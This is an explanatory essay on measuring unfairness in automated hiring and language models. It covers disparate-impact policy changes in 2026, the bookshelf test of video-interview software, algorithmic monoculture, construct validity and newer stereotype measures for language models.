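The US government is abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. Under this theory, an employer can be liable for unequal results it did not intend. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that President Trump's Executive Order 14281, from 2025, aims to end this kind of liability in every field as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory.

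The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal hiring whatever their likely intent. An employer that relies on this opinion to stop testing its software takes a risk because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the opinion does not have the force of law and workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII.

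The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and it was apparently still pending in early December. Withdrawal would not change Title VII. The EEOC can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so only Congress or the courts can remove the liability. But employers would lose the standard for judging which gaps are likely to cause trouble and for justifying a test that produces one.

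Fourteen states, including New York, California and Illinois, have taken the opposite position. In September 2026, the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* from their attorneys general described disparate impact as a longstanding and constitutional tool, and said that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new duties, but in it the attorneys general tell companies in their states that they intend to keep enforcing existing ones. A national employer therefore has reason to keep measuring its selection rates even if no federal agency asks for them.

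The EU's AI Act, which treats hiring software as high-risk, relies more on the developer's process than on a ratio. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also address the risk that its biased outputs will feed back into its data. The Act does not specify which fairness criterion to use or how large a gap is acceptable. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to supply some of the technical detail.

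The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a political agreement has postponed them while work on standards and guidance continues, according to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* by Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026). They want to use the delay to widen the assessments. They argue that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen what its system should predict can certify an unequal policy, as an audit of the health-care algorithm might have done if it had looked only at spending. They want auditors to ask who set the goal, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

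American researchers are about to lose one of the few datasets that show change over time. Since 1966, large companies have reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year by job category. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end these reports along with similar ones from other kinds of employer. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes the commission's 2–1 vote on December 8 to end the companies' reports. The reports could not show why a workforce was unequal or follow individual people, but they let the agency compare the same company's jobs across decades.

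## Whether harms that are hard to count can be measured

Selection rates, error rates and workforce reports show who received what, but not how a system depicts people, whether it judges them on anything relevant, or whether anyone will explain or reconsider a decision. Some critics doubt that fairness criteria can capture such harms. Others reply that social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly.

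### Four harms that selection rates leave out

A system can harm a group without refusing its members anything, by depicting the group in a demeaning or stereotyped way or by leaving it out. Researchers call this representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a dataset of machine-written text. "Gay men are not very masculine" stereotypes a group, and "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" demeans one. "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" denies that a group exists, which the paper calls erasure.

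Being judged by an irrelevant test can be demeaning. Some hiring tools, for example, measure how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that making applicants' prospects depend on performing for a robot and guessing which tricks will work demeans them.

An arbitrary decision does more harm if nobody has to explain it and the person affected cannot appeal. An applicant whom a tool rejects for no good reason may never learn why. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often relying on flawed data and giving them no chance to appeal. Narayanan notes that the scandal over one such system in the Netherlands led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign.

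If many employers use the same tool, it can repeat the same mistake about a person each time they apply for a job. By May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the worry that a shared algorithm could exclude some applicants from a market entirely.

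### The bookshelf test

In the bookshelf experiment that Narayanan cites, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting in 2021 tested software from Retorio, a Munich company, that rates applicants' personalities from a video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes the results. The software rated an Asian man as much more conscientious and much less neurotic when he had a bookshelf or a picture behind him. Darkening a video of a Black woman lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Glasses and a headscarf changed a white actress's scores. Changes to the sound had little effect.

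Retorio replied that such things also count in a normal job interview, which is probably true, since human interviewers notice furniture too. But Retorio advertises personality profiles that do not depend on gender, age or ethnicity, and employers buy such software partly to avoid interviewers' prejudices.

The journalists tested one product on a few people. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) cites a similar test of another company's tool, myInterview, whose personality scores changed with the language the applicant spoke. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets visitors see how lighting, glasses or a filter changes their scores. This demonstration shows how such faults can arise, but not how common they are in commercial products.

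Equal selection rates would not correct any of this. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 300 in each group have a bookshelf behind them. The tool recommends 60% of the applicants with a bookshelf and 30% of those without. It recommends 390 men (180 + 210) and 390 women, so an auditor would report a selection-rate ratio of 1.00. A bookshelf would still double an applicant's chances. Rejected applicants would still not know why they were rejected, and they would probably be rejected again by any other employer that used the same tool.

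### The argument that fairness criteria cannot reach these harms

Narayanan's criticisms suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A fairness criterion needs an event to count and a group to compare.
2. Some harms lack one or both.
3. Institutions act on what they count.

If all three are true, institutions that rely on fairness criteria will leave some harms unaddressed.

People can measure some wrongs without comparing groups, although fairness criteria generally need a comparison and even the individual criteria make one. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, a mistake the claimant can prove with only a payslip.

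Some harms that seem to lack a comparison may have one outside the records of a single system. If everyone who applies to a call centre has to take the same silly test, an audit of that employer finds no gap. But Narayanan points out that companies rarely use such tests to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. They use them mostly for lower-paid jobs. A survey of several occupations could count who has to take them.

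Researchers can compare how often people are rejected everywhere they apply with how often that would happen by chance. Bommasani and colleagues did this using the rejection rate of each pymetrics position. For a rough estimate, suppose that every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and that the decisions were independent. About 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would then be rejected from all four, but 10% actually were. Of those who applied to ten, about 0.02% would be rejected from all ten, but 4% actually were.

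Researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. By the software's standards, everyone in the sample was suitable for at least one job.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments on standard fairness datasets that systems trained on the same data produced more uniform results, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model in which shared tools can leave employers worse off but improve the average result for applicants. The two findings are compatible because the average can improve while a few people lose every opportunity.

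Some philosophers argue that an arbitrary hiring rule wrongs nobody if only one employer uses it, but wrongs applicants if a whole industry does, because it then closes off so many opportunities. On that view, counting repeated rejections measures much of what is wrong with arbitrary decisions. Someone who thinks every applicant deserves a sensible reason would not be satisfied with the count.

Harms that fall on everyone are a better example for the sceptic. Narayanan asks us to suppose ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Jailing people for crimes they might commit could still be unjust, because it fails to treat them as responsible for their choices. Comparing defendants with one another cannot settle whether the practice is unjust.

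There is good evidence that institutions act on what they count. In Narayanan's experience, regulators mostly ask about selection rates, and vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits. But institutions also respond to other pressures, as when the Dutch cabinet resigned over a scandal. Drage and Mackereth report that HireVue stopped using AI to analyse video after an external audit. Since 2020, Illinois has required companies that use AI to assess video interviews to say what general types of characteristics the AI considers.

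Institutions also tend to measure the harms they already know how to fix. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. Several said they gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it. A new measure may therefore achieve little unless someone also finds a way to reduce the harm.

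The sceptical argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on fairness criteria alone, but it does not show that the harms cannot be measured, because measurement includes much more than these criteria.

### How social scientists measure what they cannot see

Psychologists measure intelligence and sociologists measure social status by inferring them from things they can observe. They call a concept measured this way a construct. Jacobs and Wallach recommend the same approach for fairness. They ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. They also ask about its construct validity, which is how well it captures the concept it is meant to measure.

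Many US school districts rate teachers with a "value-added" score, which estimates a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test results.

| Check | Question | Teacher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the measure give the same result again if nothing has changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A 90-point jump does not |
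| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept, and nothing else? | Test results are only part of what makes a teacher effective |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Teachers scored lower at schools with more poor pupils and English learners |
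| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it does not use? | An auditor could check whether pupils of high-scoring teachers do better years later |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded theories about the concept? | Scores this erratic would support few theories about teaching |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Some teachers lost their jobs, and schools taught to the test |

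Jacobs and Wallach discuss the lower scores at disadvantaged schools as a consequence of using the measure. They suggest that the score partly reflects pupils' circumstances, and consider another possible explanation, that better teachers avoid those schools, much less likely. In their view, validity is a matter of degree, and establishing it takes argument as well as statistics. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), an early attempt to apply their list, used it to assess a measure of how far search rankings reinforce gender stereotypes.

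Jacobs and Wallach then apply the idea to fairness. They call it an essentially contested construct because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS each measured a different one. Their dispute was about values, and putting it in mathematical terms made it harder for the people affected to take part. Jacobs and Wallach add that a comparison of rates cannot fully capture any idea of fairness that depends on justice.

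The same checks expose faults in the four-fifths rule when people use it to measure fair hiring. It has weak content validity because it leaves out whether the hiring test was relevant to the job. It has weak discriminant validity because the ratio also depends on how selective the employer is.

An auditor could check the video software in this way without defining dignity. If a score rises when someone adds a bookshelf to the picture, it measures something besides personality. To test predictive validity, the auditor would compare scores with later job performance, ideally including some people the software had rejected. Narayanan knows of no vendor of such tools that has allowed this kind of independent audit.

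Evidence that a test is irrelevant captures only part of the indignity to applicants, so researchers can also ask them how they felt. The Technical University of Munich's *How Avatar Appearances Shape Perceptions of AI Hiring* describes an experiment in which 215 people had a simulated job interview with an AI avatar that matched their race, gender, both or neither. Participants filled in a survey before and after receiving the same standard rejection. According to MCML's *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026), most trusted the avatar until they were rejected, and those who matched only its race or only its gender felt the most unfairly treated.

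Researchers can therefore measure whether people feel unfairly treated, but that feeling isn't a reliable guide to how a system treated them. Everyone in the experiment got the same rejection, yet some groups felt worse treated than others. An applicant who was treated unfairly may also have no complaint if they have never heard of the bookshelf effect. Convergent validity is also hard to establish for a measure of dignity, because there is no trusted older measure to compare it with.

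### Measuring stereotypes in language models

Most recent attempts to measure representational harm concern language models. Researchers first have to decide what to count. Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as describing members of a group as alike and different from others, in a way that implies real members have the trait described. This includes flattering stereotypes. They also say that the harm lies in the effects of a system's words, such as strengthening a social hierarchy, and not in the words themselves. Counting stereotyped sentences therefore measures possible causes of harm.

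People then have to identify the stereotypes. For *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of several languages, three native speakers judged each example. They chose a single label covering whether it contained a stereotype, whether the stereotype concerned gender, race or religion, and whether it was positive or negative. After removing ambiguous cases, the researchers kept only the examples on which all three speakers agreed.

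Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable but favours obvious stereotypes. If each judge has a 95% chance of choosing the expected label for a blatant example, all three will do so 86% of the time. If the chance is 70% for a subtle example, all three will do so only 34% of the time. A model could do well on the resulting test and still produce many subtle stereotypes.

Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use language models to label text. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) used them to study how AI agents describe people on a social network for agents, and checked 280 of the labels against three human judges. Two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, were fairly consistent about whether a post contained a stereotype but less consistent about which kind.

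Agreement between models is weak evidence, because they may have the same biases. Törnberg (2026) collected more than four million judgements from 19 models for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. In one experiment, the models rated texts on 39 tasks while the names in the texts varied. Eighteen models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and eighteen rated them as less confident. A researcher who used such a model to find hostile text could get a racially biased count. When the models rated how hireable a person was, they favoured minority names, so a hiring test alone would not have revealed these stereotypes.

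Another method avoids judges by measuring the probability a model assigns to particular sentences. A common version compares the same statement about two groups, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. Each score is the average logarithm of the probability of each word or part of a word in the ending, so a score closer to zero means a more likely ending.

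| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The usual test uses only the first row, which suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths, but the second row suggests the opposite. Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions for 17 to 30% of the stereotypes they tested across nine model configurations and four languages.

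Their solution is to subtract the second difference from the first:

−0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15

This cancels any general tendency of the model to assign higher probability to sentences about girls. The positive result means that the model links "good", relative to "bad", more with boys, so the usual test gave the wrong direction.

They also propose a measure without a plus or minus sign, so that opposite biases do not cancel out in an average. It first converts the scores into the chance of "good" if "good" and "bad" were the only choices, which is about 53% for boys and 49% for girls in this example. It then calculates how much knowing the group helps to predict the ending, from 0 bits (no help) to 1 bit (the group fully determines the ending). The result here is about 0.001 bits, so the model's bias on this one stereotype is slight.

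The new measures are only moderately robust to rewordings of a stereotype. They can't handle statements such as "Working women can't be good mothers", where changing the group also requires changing the rest of the sentence. They also measure the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, which may not reflect what its users read.

The people responsible for testing products make little use of public measures. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 such people, and all had run into obstacles that kept them from using some of these measures. One found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Half distrusted public test sets because developers might already have trained their models on them. Many built private tests to suit their own products, but outsiders cannot easily check those tests. One participant asked "when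 will this number become problematic?", a question that remains even when the measure is sound.

### Why software can be easier to check than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law gives investigators access to the right records. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it. With software, an investigator can inspect the training data and resubmit the same application with one detail changed.

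The bookshelf test supports this argument. The journalists could alter a video and get a new score, but a human interviewer cannot form a first impression of the same person twice. The pymetrics study also depended on rerunning decisions, because recruiters at dozens of companies could not have assessed the same 939 people for hundreds of jobs.

Narayanan agrees that bias is relatively easy to measure in centralised, automated systems, and sees this as one reason discrimination by algorithms has received so much attention. But an investigator needs access, and pymetrics was unusual in granting it. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring them to.

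In his 2022 lecture, Narayanan grants that almost none of the limits he describes are inherent to quantitative work, and he wants researchers to spend more time building good datasets and describing what is in them. He spent about two years trying to detect discriminatory advertising and pricing on websites, but failed because the available methods were too fragile. Others later partly succeeded. Meanwhile, his team used the data it had collected to document how websites track their visitors. This took only simple counting, and the findings helped persuade companies and lawmakers to act.

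### Not measured, not measurable, or not a matter for a score

People who say that numbers miss a harm may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

People who call a harm hard to count may mean that nobody has measured it yet, in which case the response is to collect better data. For example, nobody had measured how often employers that share a vendor reject the same applicants until Bommasani and colleagues obtained data that followed applicants between employers.

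People who say a harm can't be measured may mean that no one could ever measure it. This is a much stronger claim than that measuring it is hard, and difficult first attempts don't prove it. The claim is most plausible where people disagree about what the harm is. A survey can show how many applicants felt demeaned by a video interview, but it can't settle whether the interview demeaned an applicant who didn't mind. Even then, researchers can measure several definitions of the harm separately and label each result.

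People who say a harm cannot be measured may mean that nobody should reduce it to a score, even a perfectly accurate one. If the state owes an accused person a hearing, a low rate of false accusations does not replace the hearing. A score can also change behaviour for the worse, as when schools manipulated the results that determined teachers' ratings. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measurement if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. A more accurate measure would not answer this objection, because the objection is to how people use the number.

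The objection to counting such harms can go too far. If a company refuses to count the stereotypes its product produces because the experience of them is personal, it makes it harder for anyone to show that there are many. People can also count a harm without agreeing to trade it off against profit.

### Interviews, complaints, participation and appeals

Interviews can reveal a problem that nobody thought to count. Harvey and colleagues used interviews to learn why public tests go unused, which they could not have learned from the test scores. But few people agreed to take part, and the researchers warn that 12 interviews cannot show how common each problem is.

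People don't always know about a pattern that affects them. Narayanan retells the story of a British screenwriter who was surprised to learn that only 20% of the country's screenwriters were women. Screenwriters seldom meet one another, and she had never considered the question. A count can show people that others share their situation.

Complaints have a similar weakness. A claimant whose benefit is cut by hundreds of pounds is likely to notice, but an applicant whom a tool marks down for a plain background sees only a rejection. People may also stay silent because they need the next job. Few complaints can therefore mean a system works well or its faults are hard to see.

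Participation lets the people affected help decide what a system should do and what its auditors should measure. This matters most when people disagree about values, as Jacobs and Wallach think they do in many disputes over fairness. But the people a company consults may not represent everyone, and the company may ignore them. Consultation also happens mostly during design, as Narayanan notes, so it does little for someone who receives a wrong decision two years later.

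An explanation and a right of appeal can help that person correct a false record or point out something the system ignored, without having to prove that the system treats her group worse. Their value depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If the reviewer can check only whether the software ran correctly, an applicant whose score fell because of a plain wall behind her will lose her appeal.

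Appeals also help only those who make them. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 people, 40 of them appeal and 20 win. The employer then knows of 20 mistakes, but there may be none or several hundred more among the 960 people who did not appeal. To estimate how many, it would have to review a random sample of those rejections.
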